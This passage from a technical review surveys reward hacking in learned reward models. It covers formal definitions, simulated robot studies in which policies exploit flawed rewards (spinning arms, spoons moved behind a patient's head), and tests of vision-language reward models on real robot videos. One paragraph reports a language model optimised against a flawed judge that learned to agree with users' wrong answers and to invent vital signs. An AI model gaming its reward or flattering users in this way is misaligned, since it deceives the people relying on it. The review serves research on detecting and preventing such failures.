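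true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) × (learned gain / σ_learned − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here the gains are per step, and χ² measures how much the trained policy's state visits differ from the initial policy's. Suppose that in the jamming example the cup is on the shelf for half of the initial policy's steps. The two rewards then have a correlation of 0.98. But training raises the share of steps spent in jammed states from 1% to 90%, so χ² is about 80. By the formula, the true reward can then fall by as much as 0.51 per step, and the jamming robot's falls by 0.50.

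Laidlaw and colleagues tested the two kinds of penalty in a simulator that doses insulin. The true reward measured the patient's health, while the reward used in training prioritised saving money on insulin. Training without a penalty lowered the true return from the initial policy's −72.6 thousand to −599 thousand. The best penalty on actions gave −73.4 thousand, no improvement on the initial policy. The best penalty on visits gave −47.6 thousand, close to the −43.4 thousand from training on the true reward. The flawed reward was written by hand, so the experiment is evidence about penalties but not about learned reward models.

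### Distribution shift and reward hacking

The jammed cup is a case of both distribution shift and reward hacking. The policy reaches states that the data hardly cover, and optimisation drives it towards them because the reward model scores them too high. Small changes to the example can produce either problem without the other.

Suppose someone lowers the shelf, and the initial policy now jams the cup by accident in 30% of its steps. The reward model's mean error rises to 0.30 before any training, so this is distribution shift without hacking. Now suppose the shelf stays where it was and the reward model gives jammed states −1 instead of +1. The mean error on the data is still 0.01, because it ignores the sign of the error. But training depends on the sign, so it now steers the robot away from jammed states and the error does no harm.

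Hacking can also happen without much shift. Suppose a reward model scores 100 ways of grasping a cup, all equally good and all common in the data, and its errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The grasp with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, so it will be overrated by about 0.25 on average. Here the error only inflates the score, but if the grasps differed slightly in quality, a worse one could get the highest score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of selection on error *regressional* Goodhart, and uses *extremal* Goodhart for optimisation that pushes a system outside the range where the measure and the goal are correlated.

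Labels from new states can repair the effects of distribution shift only if the labels are correct. The case in which OpenAI's simulated robot placed its hand in front of the camera is more troubling, because more labels from the same camera would have reinforced the mistake.

The formal definition of reward hacking doesn't mention data at all. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

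J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. So there is some change of policy that looks like an improvement under one reward and makes things worse under the other. Placing and jamming the cup are such a pair, with true returns of 80 and 0 and learned returns of 80 and 90.

Unhackability is a very demanding standard. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A learned reward that leaves out the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but not if the robot can act at random. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a learned return of 0, while cleaning only the attic half of the time has a return of 0.5 under both, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if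 the set of policies being compared contains some policy together with all small variations of it, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all the policies in the set identically or one of the rewards gives them all the same return. This remains true when the set is limited to nearly optimal policies.

According to an earlier theorem, less trivial unhackable pairs exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from that theorem. The policies must not all lie on one line when each is represented by how often it visits each state-action pair.

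Almost any imperfect learned reward is therefore hackable, so calling a reward hackable gives an engineer limited information. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Their definition also counts cases where a policy with a low learned return has a very high true return, and training is unlikely to find such policies. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a narrower definition, in which the learned reward must correlate with the true reward on the initial policy's steps, and hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the learned reward then earns less true reward than the initial policy did. This is closer to what people usually worry about, but the result depends on the initial policy. If a robot never placed a cup before training, jamming cups afterwards does not count as hacking unless its true reward falls below what it earned before.

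### From possible failures to likely ones

The theorems of Fluri and colleagues assume an adversary chooses the reward model, within the permitted error. Gradient descent does not choose adversarially, and Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning often does better than its worst case. He leaves open how many real failures come from the mismatch he analyses. The theorems give no failure rate, but they do show that a reward model's accuracy on held-out data does not imply that it is safe to optimise.

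In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a substitute reward first raises and then lowers the true return in small artificial environments such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of random rewards, took one as the true reward, and blended the other into it in steps to get substitutes that ranged from nearly right to badly wrong. They then optimised each substitute with increasing strength. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure is not the chance that a robot will fail, because it depends on the mixture of environments and rewards, includes drops of any size, and leaves out substitutes that did harm from the start.

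A neural network tends to give similar scores to states that look alike, so overrated failures may well be close to successful states, where a policy that is learning the task will come across them. But a policy can't exploit an error it never finds. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that the damage depends on which outcome the model misjudges. Scoring a bad outcome above the best one is the obvious danger, but even a middling score can slow training if the initial policy produces the bad outcome more often than the best one.

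Regret also depends on how bad the worst possible policy is, because it is measured as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst returns. Suppose the robot in the cup task could also smash crockery, for a true return of −720. The gap would then be 800, and the jamming robot's regret would fall from 1 to 0.1, although it behaves exactly as before. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object to using the best and worst returns as reference points. They argue that a policy can fall short of the best and still be beneficial, and that the worst case describes a malicious agent, which isn't what most people fear from a badly specified reward. Their threshold is instead the value that results if nobody deploys the agent. By that standard, a robot that jams cups is neither harmful nor beneficial, while one that smashes them is clearly worse than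 no robot.

### What better coverage buys

In the cup example, the trained policy visits jammed states 90 times as often as they appear in the data, so the reward model's mean error is 90 times as large on the states the policy visits. Better coverage of jammed states would make the same average error less harmful. If they made up 10% of the data and the mean error were still 0.01, the model could overrate them by at most 0.1 on average. Jamming the cup would then have a learned return of about 9, against 80 for placing it, so the error would no longer cause the model to rank jamming above placing.

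Ten times as many runs from the same policy would not change that ratio, because jammed states would still make up 1% of the steps. The labels have to come from a different mix of states. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) studied which outputs to label when training language models. They prove that regret is at most half the product of the strength of optimisation, a coverage factor, and the variance of the error on the labelled sample. The coverage factor is large if optimisation could make some output far more common than it is in that sample. They therefore choose outputs to label by sampling from the model that would result from optimising the flawed reward, with extra weight on that model's less likely outputs.

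In one experiment, a language model answered trivia questions after the user had voiced a wrong answer, and the flawed judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions at first and on 37.7% after optimisation. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error above 33%, because 97% of those labels fell on correct answers. With 256 labels placed by the new method, the error was 2.1%. In a second experiment, eight labelled medical notes were enough to make a difference. After training, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs if the eight had come from the model's ordinary output, and 1.0% if they had come from the new method. (Another language model, not a physician, supplied the reference judgments.)

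The equivalent for a robot would be to train it on the flawed reward, watch what it does, and label those runs. This resembles the repeated labelling of Christiano and colleagues, but it takes robot time and the robot may break some cups. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a less demanding option, which is to reuse the old labels and give more weight to those for behaviour similar to the current policy's. However, reweighting can't supply labels for states that nobody recorded.

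A more cautious learner needs less coverage. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee when the data cover a good target policy, even if they don't cover everything else. The learner considers all the rewards that fit the labels reasonably well and chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. If the data contain many successful placements and hardly any jammed cups, some of those rewards will give jamming a low score, so the robot places the cup. The data therefore don't need to include every possible failure, but the robot will also pass up a better method that they don't contain.

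## Simulated tasks with a known true reward

In a simulator, researchers can compute the true reward of any behaviour, so they can train a reward model as usual, optimise a policy against it, and check how much true reward the policy receives. Tien and colleagues did the first systematic study of this kind on rewards learned from comparisons, using small networks on measured features. Before that, most of the evidence was anecdotal.

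The main experiments cover three tasks. In the reaching task, an arm with two joints must bring its tip to a target, and the true reward at each step is the negative sum of the distance to the target and the squared size of the joint torques. In assistive feeding, a robot arm carries food on a spoon to a simulated patient's mouth. The true reward combines the distance from spoon to mouth, the effort, the food that ends up in the mouth or on the floor, and several measures of comfort, such as the force on the patient. In itch scratching, an arm with seven joints must scratch a spot on a patient's arm. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the spot, has moved more than a minimum distance since its last contact, and presses no harder than a set limit.

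For each task, Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on the true reward, then recorded 324 runs in which the policy acted at random 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the time. They labelled all 52,326 possible pairs of runs by true return. The 1,770 test pairs came from separate runs. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, for a million steps each, and averaged the results over three repetitions.

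| | Reaching | Feeding | Itch scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's test accuracy | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |
| True return of the two policies (learned / true) | −42.7 / −5.6 | −27.4 / 128.9 | −47.2 / 248.4 |
| Learned return of the two policies (learned / true) | 45.0 / 3.4 | 277.2 / 124.0 | 16.6 / 10.3 |

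More data raised the accuracy but did not reliably improve the policy. With 40 runs (780 pairs), the reaching model had an accuracy of 93.9% and its policy had a true return of −13.3. With 324 runs, the accuracy rose to 96.6% but the true return fell to −42.7. More data did help with feeding, where success rose from 6% to 60%, but success at itch scratching never got above 1%.

### Was it the reward or the optimiser?

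A bad policy doesn't prove that the learned reward was bad, because reinforcement learning often fails for other reasons. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) raises this objection to the usual practice of judging a learned reward by the policy it produces.

Tien and colleagues deal with the problem by scoring both policies with the learned reward. If the policy trained on the true reward scores higher, the optimiser has failed to find a policy with a higher learned reward, and the reinforcement learning is at least partly to blame. If the bad policy scores higher, better optimisation would not lead to the good one, because it would move towards even higher learned scores. The last row of the table shows that the bad policy scored higher in all three tasks. The learned return of the spinning arm was 13 times that of the reaching arm.

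This shows only that the learned reward ranks these two policies in the wrong order. More optimisation would help if a third policy scored higher than both and also did the task well, but that seems unlikely given how these rewards went wrong.

The check can also show that the reward model is not the main problem. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards, the policy trained on the learned reward had a true return of only 1,237, compared with 3,447 for the policy trained on the true reward. But with the largest dataset, the learned reward ranked the two policies correctly, with 191 for the bad one and 816 for the good one, so the low true return was mostly due to the reinforcement learning. With the smallest dataset, it ranked them wrongly, with 1,608 for the bad policy and 1,101 for the good one. Tien and colleagues attribute the better result to the simplicity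 of the task. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which is one of the reward model's inputs.

### How each reward went wrong

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin as fast as it could. In the recorded runs, states with high joint velocity had slightly higher true reward on average, and Tien and colleagues found that the network had picked up this weak correlation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the network adds 0.01 to the reward for each unit of joint velocity, and missing the target lowers the reward by 0.2 per step. If velocities in the recorded runs differ by about 5 units, the velocity term changes the score by about 0.05, which is rarely enough to reverse a comparison. But an arm that spins at 100 units gains 1 per step from the velocity term, five times what it loses by missing the target. The learned reward also had the wrong sign on the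 vertical gap between the arm and the target, and it rewarded torque at the second joint when it should have penalised it.

The model correctly scored a folded arm below a reaching arm when the folded arm was not spinning, so a test set of such comparisons would not have revealed the mis-ranking.

In the feeding task, let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along one axis, negative in front of the face, zero at the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward includes a penalty that grows with the distance |d|, while the learned reward rises with d. In front of the face, d equals −|d|, so the two agree. Most recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, so comparisons between them could not reveal the difference. The true reward penalizes a spoon 10 centimetres past the mouth as much as one 10 centimetres short of it, but the learned reward scores the spoon past the mouth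 higher than one at the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

In the itch-scratching task, the learned reward again wrongly used a signed distance. It also gave the movement commands for the last two joints more weight than they have under the true reward. The resulting policy held the tool near the itch and turned the last section of the arm in a circle.

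In all three tasks, the network had learned a nearly linear function of the inputs that mattered most. Such a function can fit the recorded range well, but it continues without limit outside that range, where the optimiser can pursue ever higher predicted rewards.

### What made it worse

Eight of the 13 inputs to the reaching model have no direct effect on the true reward: the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the joint velocities and the target's coordinates. Tien and colleagues call such inputs *distractors*. Removing all the distractors made the policy much better, and its performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Validation accuracy also rose slightly without them, so the data contained some evidence against using them, but too little to keep the network from doing so.

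Removing distractors did not help in the feeding task. The distance between spoon and mouth is relevant to the reward, but the network had learned the wrong relationship between the two. Limiting the inputs to relevant ones would therefore still have led the robot to move the spoon behind the head.

Tien and colleagues tested the effect of label errors with four kinds of simulated labeller. One chose at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, one gave slightly less weight to earlier parts of a run, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry labeller or the one that skipped poor pairs had test accuracy at least as high as those trained on error-free labels, but led to far worse policies. Some models with a validation accuracy of 0.995 led to worse policies than models trained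 on less data with an accuracy of 0.985.

With unlimited comparisons, the Bradley-Terry labeller's errors would help to reveal the gaps between runs. But the experiment had only one label per pair, and fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong, which is too few errors to estimate the gaps but evidently enough to damage the policy. Adding more comparisons from this labeller seemed to make the results worse, even though the share of wrong labels stayed about the same.

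Hiding information had the largest single effect. In the feeding task, the policy succeeded in 97% of runs when the reward model could observe how much food was in the mouth, on the floor and so on, but in 4% when it could not. Without the food information, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99% of runs even though it couldn't see the food either, so only the reward model needed this information. The labels depended on the food, and the network had to fit them using its other inputs.

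With the largest dataset, larger reward models steadily improved the feeding policy. In reaching, performance first improved with network size but then fell below that of the smallest network, and on small datasets larger networks did worse. The food test's 97% success rate, compared with 60% in the main experiment, seems to come from a larger network, because the measurements reported for that test match those of a model with three layers of 256 units. If so, enough capacity and data could largely fix the spoon error.

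In the itch-scratching task, the policy failed even when Tien and colleagues gave the reward model more data, more capacity, error-free labels and every input on which the true reward depends, and removed distractors. Adding one input that indicates whether the robot has just performed a scratch helped. The network could have computed this from the tool's position, previous position and force, but it would have had to learn that each matters only in combination with the others. Tien and colleagues suspect that it instead learned simple correlations that hold throughout a run.

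### Inspecting a learned reward

Tien and colleagues used three tools to find out what their reward models had learned.

A *gradient saliency map* shows how much the predicted reward would change if each input changed slightly. To make one, a researcher feeds a run through the network and computes the derivative ∂R/∂x for every input x at every step. Tien and colleagues placed these maps beside a record of each input's range during the run. Both were necessary for the spinning arm, because the derivative with respect to joint velocity was small but the velocities covered an enormous range. From the map alone, velocity might have seemed hardly to matter. In the feeding task, the derivative with respect to the signed distance stayed nearly constant, when it should have changed sign as the spoon passed the mouth.

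The method comes from *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020), which recommends using saliency maps to form hypotheses and hand-made inputs to test them. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on a small grid in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for covering a goal block. The saliency map suggested that the network ignored where the goal had been before the move, so they guessed that it gave 1 whenever no goal block was visible. To check, they removed the goal, and the network gave nearly 1. With two goals on the grid and the agent on one of them, it gave nearly 0. Yet a policy trained on this reward did almost as well as one trained on the true reward, even on a grid with two goals. They conclude that saliency maps can show what a learned reward responds to, but not whether that will make a policy perform worse.

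The second tool measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reward model's data. Let p be the distribution of state-action pairs in the data and q their distribution under the trained policy. The KL divergence from p to q is the average of log(p/q) over the data. To estimate it, Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to tell apart 50 runs from each source. The output of a good classifier, before its conversion to a probability, approximates log(p/q). Tien and colleagues then added the divergence in the opposite direction. In the feeding task, the total was 4.7 when the reward model could observe the food and 45.7 when it could not. A value as large as 45.7 means that the classifier could separate the two sets almost perfectly, and the exact number probably means little.

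A high divergence is a warning that the reward model's scores may be unreliable, but it does not measure harm. In the feeding task, removing distractors raised the divergence from 4.7 to 7.0. In the reaching task with the largest dataset, the divergence was slightly lower with noisy labels (6.7) than with error-free ones (7.4).

The third tool, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), compares the learned reward with the true one and ignores differences that cannot affect the best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed it in two steps. The first removes potential-based shaping by replacing each reward with

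C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where E is the average over actions A and states S and S′ drawn at random from fixed distributions. If shaping lowers the reward for leaving s, it lowers R(s, a, s′) and R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the subtraction cancels it. The other terms cancel the shaping of s′ and any constant. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions. The distance is

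EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The choice of transitions matters a great deal, as these distances from the true reward show:

| Reward model | On the reward model's data | On states from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
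| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

On its own data, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one trained on correct labels, but on the states that the policies visited, it was farther away. The gaps in the feeding rows are small, and the figures average only three repetitions. The gap was larger in the comparison of network sizes, where the larger network had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true reward on the data and practically none during policy training.

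The original data sometimes showed signs of the problem. On that data, the EPIC distance was 0.684 for the model without the food information and 0.165 for the model with it.

Gleave and colleagues showed that the choice of transitions matters, using a reward they call Mirage. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one false goal on the far side of a wall, where it is higher. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from a random policy and close to zero on those from an expert, although a policy trained on it performed terribly. On a mixture of expert and random behaviour, the distance was 0.397. But a mixture can still omit relevant behaviour. The runs in Tien and colleagues' experiments mixed expert and random actions, and none included an arm spinning at full speed.

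EPIC also has a weakness with learned rewards because its first step pairs states at random, so the network has to score impossible transitions, such as a household robot jumping across a room. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) tested the consequences on a reaching arm in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*. EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted directly to reward values, with distances of 0.165 and 0.182. But the policy trained on the preference-based reward had a return of 32.8, compared with 82.3 for the other. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the robot's movement so that it scores mostly possible transitions, and it ranked the two rewards correctly. They warn, however, that DARD becomes sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions all have similar rewards, as they do in many robot tasks with short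 time steps.

EPIC and DARD compare a learned reward with the true reward or a good substitute. Saliency maps and the divergence estimate still work on a real robot because they require only the reward model, its data and some runs of the policy.

### Two repairs that failed

Since the bad policies had reached states unlike those in the reward model's training data, Tien and colleagues tried penalising them for it. They used a classifier trained to distinguish that data from a trained policy's states to estimate how far the two diverged, then subtracted the estimate from the learned reward. None of the penalty strengths they tried, from 0.01 to 10, helped. The policy learned to exploit the classifier as well, and performance got worse.

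This doesn't rule out penalizing the states a policy visits, which worked well in Laidlaw and colleagues' insulin simulator. Tien and colleagues kept the classifier fixed while the policy trained, so, like the reward model, it had errors outside its training data. A policy could presumably earn a high score by finding states that resembled neither the recorded runs nor those of the earlier bad policy.

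They also tried collecting new labels as the policy changed, as Christiano and colleagues had done. In each of 50 rounds they took ten runs from the current policy, labelled all pairs among them and all pairs with the older runs, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The reward model's test error was very low by the end, but the policy was still poor. This is the study's most puzzling result, because in each round they labelled behaviour that the current reward overrated, which in theory is the right thing to do. Tien and colleagues describe the trial as preliminary and do not explain why it failed.

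Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) report in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* that choosing labels more carefully can help even without new runs. They built six small grid tasks, each with a misleading clue. In some, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. If the recorded runs go straight to the goal and end there, still water predicts success, but the water would also settle if the agent stopped anywhere else.

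With standard training, the network learned the goal in some repetitions and the clue in others. On a task that also contained lava, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8 over five repetitions. Chen and colleagues then picked the recorded run whose position in the ranking would be most informative about the network's weights, found its place by comparing it with runs they had already ranked, and derived further labels from the complete ranking. With the same number of comparisons, this raised the average return to 17.7 and cut the standard deviation to 2.0. The method did better on four of the six tasks and made little difference on the other two. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that five repetitions provide fairly weak statistical evidence.

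### Rewards that cannot train a second policy

When a reward model and a policy train together, the policy can behave well even though a new policy trained on the finished reward model would not learn the same behaviour. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, had already found such failures by freezing learned rewards and training new policies on them. Gleave and colleagues saw the same problem in a maze task with two rewards learned from demonstrations. The policies trained alongside those rewards had returns of about −5, as good as those from training on the true reward, while new policies had returns of about −27 and −31. With a reward learned from comparisons, the return in the same test was −5.6.

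McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) looked for the causes in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Using 2,000 comparisons of HalfCheetah runs with computed labels, they varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of labelling. Longer training, up to 8 million steps in total, made the original policy better but the new policies worse. Their explanation is that a policy that improves quickly supplies mostly good runs to label, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy behaviour a new policy starts with. This fits Tien and colleagues' result on HalfCheetah, where the runs ranged from random to expert behaviour and the larger datasets gave a reasonable reward.

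In a second experiment, an agent on a grid had to stay inside one of two rooms. The original policies rarely went outside, so the labels hardly constrained the reward there, and single networks sometimes gave a high reward to a spot outside. Some new policies did better than the originals, but almost as many did worse, with returns near zero. Averaging five networks removed these failures, because the networks seldom gave a falsely high reward to the same spot. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so testing only those would have missed the improvement. McKinney and colleagues caution that remedies found in such small tasks may not work in larger ones.

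In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), new policies trained on repaired rewards did nearly as well as possible in simulations of traffic, blood-sugar control and a pandemic. But in the blood-sugar task, the policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

### From small networks to present models

These experiments don't show how often a robot's reward model will fail, because Tien and colleagues specifically chose main tasks where the failure occurs. In HalfCheetah, the failure mostly disappeared with more data.

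Computed labels also differ from human ones. The simulated labellers made random or simple mistakes, while people can make the same mistake every time, like the evaluators in OpenAI's grasping task who saw only one camera angle. People may also judge by something other than summed reward. Human labels could make the failures worse, or could avoid some of them if people apply common sense that the true reward doesn't capture.

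Network size and prior training limit the comparison with present models even more. A network with a few hundred units, trained only on 324 runs of one task, has no other information about robots. A model with billions of parameters, trained on a million videos, might recognise a spinning arm as a failure even if its training never compared one with a reaching arm. It might also use shortcuts unavailable to the small networks, such as the look of the background. The results on network size are mixed, so they show no trend to extrapolate to larger models, and one can't read a saliency map of pixels as directly as a list of 13 named inputs.

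There is evidence that switching from measured features to images doesn't remove the problem. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot handle the larger of two cubes. In the training data for picking up a cube, the larger one was always red. With measured features, the reward model's accuracy fell from 98% on held-out pairs with the same colours to 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images, it fell from 83% to 17% in this task and from 100% to 5% in one that involved pulling the cube. An accuracy far below 50% means that the model was mostly choosing by colour.

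In a model trained on two tasks with measured features, increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy after the swap only from 57% to 69%. The small gain is unsurprising, because within each task every added pair had the same link between colour and size. Hwang and colleagues raised accuracy much more by attaching a reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and training the network so that the part of its representation matching the reason accounted for the choice. Accuracy after the swap was then 91% with 2,000 comparisons and 82% with 1,000, or 78% with 1,000 when only a quarter of the labels came with a reason. Their image networks were also small and specific to these tasks, and the labels and reasons were again synthetic.

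## Recorded robot runs scored by visual reward models

Researchers can't check a reward model with four billion parameters by reading the signs on a short list of inputs, and in a real kitchen they have no true reward to compare it with. Instead, they have people judge videos of past robot attempts at a task and measure how often the reward model agrees. This can reveal which real situations the model mis-ranks by human standards, but not whether a policy will learn to exploit the mistake, because the recorded runs come from policies that never trained against that model. A policy that did train against it might never produce the failures it overrates, or might find them quickly.

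### How Robometer turns video into a reward

Liang and colleagues built Robometer on Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose vision-language model. They insert a marker after each video frame, and small added networks convert the model's internal state at that marker into a progress estimate and a success probability. This state depends only on the instruction and the frames so far, so the model can score a run before it ends. To compare two videos, the model uses its internal state at a marker placed after the second video, which can draw on every frame of both.

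The network predicts progress as a probability distribution over ten points between 0 and 1, and the score is the mean of that distribution. A score of 0.5 can mean that the task looks half done, or that the model gives equal probability to the task being finished and untouched.

A policy trains on Robometer's progress and success outputs, and the comparison output mainly serves to improve them. In a Bradley-Terry model, each label acts directly on the difference between two returns. In Robometer, a comparison affects the progress scores only through the weights that all three outputs share, and the loss does not require the preferred video to get the higher progress score. The indirect method still worked better, with a Kendall's tau of 0.64 on unseen scenes, against 0.33 when Liang and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula for the comparisons.

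The training pairs come from better and worse runs of the same task, wrong instructions, and rewound video. When the instruction is wrong, the progress target is zero in every frame. In half of the wrong-instruction pairs, both videos come from the same dataset, so that the model can't simply learn which laboratory's table goes with which instruction.

If a demonstration has ten frames, the rewound version might play frames 1 to 8 and then run backwards to frame 5, with progress targets that rise to 0.8 and fall back to 0.5. This teaches the model that progress can be lost, but only through successful motions played in reverse. Reversing a video of a cup being lifted shows the cup being lowered under control, whereas in a real failure the cup slips, tips over and rolls away.

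Real failures make up a small share of Robometer's training data. About 13% of its 1.06 million runs come from collections that mix successes with failures, and nearly three quarters of those runs are simulated. Most failed runs have no frame-by-frame progress labels, because nobody knows what the right values would be. Runs without these labels can still train the comparison output to rank one run below another, but they provide no target score for the progress output at the moment the robot drops an object.

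Robometer also takes only eight frames as input at a time, always including the first and the current one. If the frames are evenly spaced, those from a 35-second run are five seconds apart. A brief collision would be in the input when it happened but could drop out afterwards, and the score could then recover. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the eight-frame limit restricts the model's memory of key events. The scores also depend on how the instruction is worded. On a video of a robot making coffee, predicted progress stalled or sometimes fell when the instruction was brief, but rose steadily when it spelled out the steps.

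### RoboReward's five-point scale

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) took a simpler approach in *RoboReward*. Their model takes a whole run as input and gives one score for how it ended: 1 for no relevant change, 2 for minimal progress, 3 for partial completion, 4 if one minor requirement is missing, and 5 for perfect completion. They chose five levels because people can label them more consistently than a continuous scale.

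Lee and colleagues took most of their material from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million demonstrations from many robots. Since these demonstrations are successes, the team made failures out of them without recording new video. One method was to pair a video with a different instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove counts as partial progress if the instruction is to put the pepper on the shelf, and as no success if the instruction is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. About a sixth of the 45,072 training examples came from RoboArena, a network of sites that tests general-purpose policies on real robots, where the failures are genuine and people scored them.

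Another vision-language model checked the artificial examples, and its instructions are ambiguous about wrong objects. Under one rule, a wrong object is grounds for a score of 3 instead of 4, which would teach RoboReward to give partial credit for handling the wrong object. Under another, the checker should reject an example if the main object in the instruction doesn't match the one in the video, which would remove many such cases from the training data. Following either rule could contribute to RoboReward's errors with wrong objects, which matter once a policy trains on its scores.

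### Three reward models against human evaluators

Tian and colleagues tested three other reward models on runs from RoboArena. ReWiND is a small network trained on demonstrations and altered copies of them. GVL is the shuffled-frame method of Ma and colleagues, used here with GPT-5. Dopamine is a vision-language model further trained on progress labels. In each RoboArena trial, an evaluator writes an instruction, several policies attempt it from similar starting positions, and the evaluator scores each run from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up each reward model's scores over the frames of each run and checked whether the totals ranked the runs in the same order as the evaluator's scores.

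The three models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly on picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 60s on turning objects to a new position and on pouring. It was between 52% and 62% on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard, compared with 50% for guessing.

The test may make the models look worse than they are because it sums the scores in each run, which can reverse the order of two runs even if every frame has the right score. Suppose one robot reaches a progress of 0.4 in the first of ten frames, then gets stuck at 0.8 for the other nine, while another advances by 0.1 per frame and finishes. The totals are 7.6 and 5.5, so the robot that got stuck ranks higher. A policy trained on summed progress would also get more reward for the stuck run, so the disagreement is real, but it doesn't always mean that the model misjudged a state. Liang and colleagues avoid the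 problem by comparing final scores.

Second, pairs from the harder tasks may be harder to rank. Most runs in RoboArena are failures, and if nearly every policy fails at wiping a whiteboard, most pairs for that task compare two failures. A person who scores two failures 10 and 15 might reverse the scores the next day. The decline from picking to tool use could therefore reflect closer comparisons as well as weaker understanding of the task.

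The frame-by-frame scores are better evidence of mis-ranked states. In a clip that Tian and colleagues recorded on their own robot, the robot had to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It lifted the lid, moved it towards the table and knocked it into the bowl, yet all three models gave the robot high scores. In a run from RoboArena, a robot poured nuts from a red cup and some landed beside the plate. The scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising as the nuts spilled.

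Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to a shortage of recorded failures. Deliberately collecting failures takes robot time and can damage the hardware, and laboratories often discard the failures they do record because policies usually learn by imitating experts. Successful videos can be altered to substitute for failures, but they don't reproduce the way a real policy fails. Labels based on progress are another substitute, but they favour any behaviour that seems to be getting closer to the goal.

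Another possible explanation is that cameras don't capture relevant information, such as contact forces or a loosening grip. Tian and colleagues reply that people judge these runs well without measuring forces. That is convincing for the lid and the nuts, since both mistakes are visible, but not for a grasp that looks firm until the object falls.

### Showing a model what failure looks like

To test their explanation, Tian and colleagues added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without any retraining. Written descriptions of common failures, condensed from evaluators' comments on each task, made little or no difference. Adding video of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where mistakes tend to be obvious.

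On harder tasks, GVL also needed an example of how the score should change during a failure. RoboArena has only one score per run, so Tian and colleagues had GVL score each pair of runs ten times and kept a set of frame-by-frame scores that agreed with the human preference. They then put the worse run and its scores into the prompt. This raised accuracy by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. In one run, the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at the drop only when the prompt included such an example.

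The improvement supports their view, but the test leaves some doubt about the cause. The examples came from the same tasks as the runs GVL scored, so they may not help on a new task. Every version of the prompt added failed runs, and none added the same number of successful runs for comparison, so some of the benefit could come from giving GVL any scored example of the task.

Robometer offers a separate check, because Liang and colleagues trained versions of it with and without failed runs. They tested these in scenes absent from the training data, with some robots that appear in that data and some that don't:

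| Training | Value-order correlation | Kendall's tau | Average final score of successes minus failures |
|---|---|---|---|
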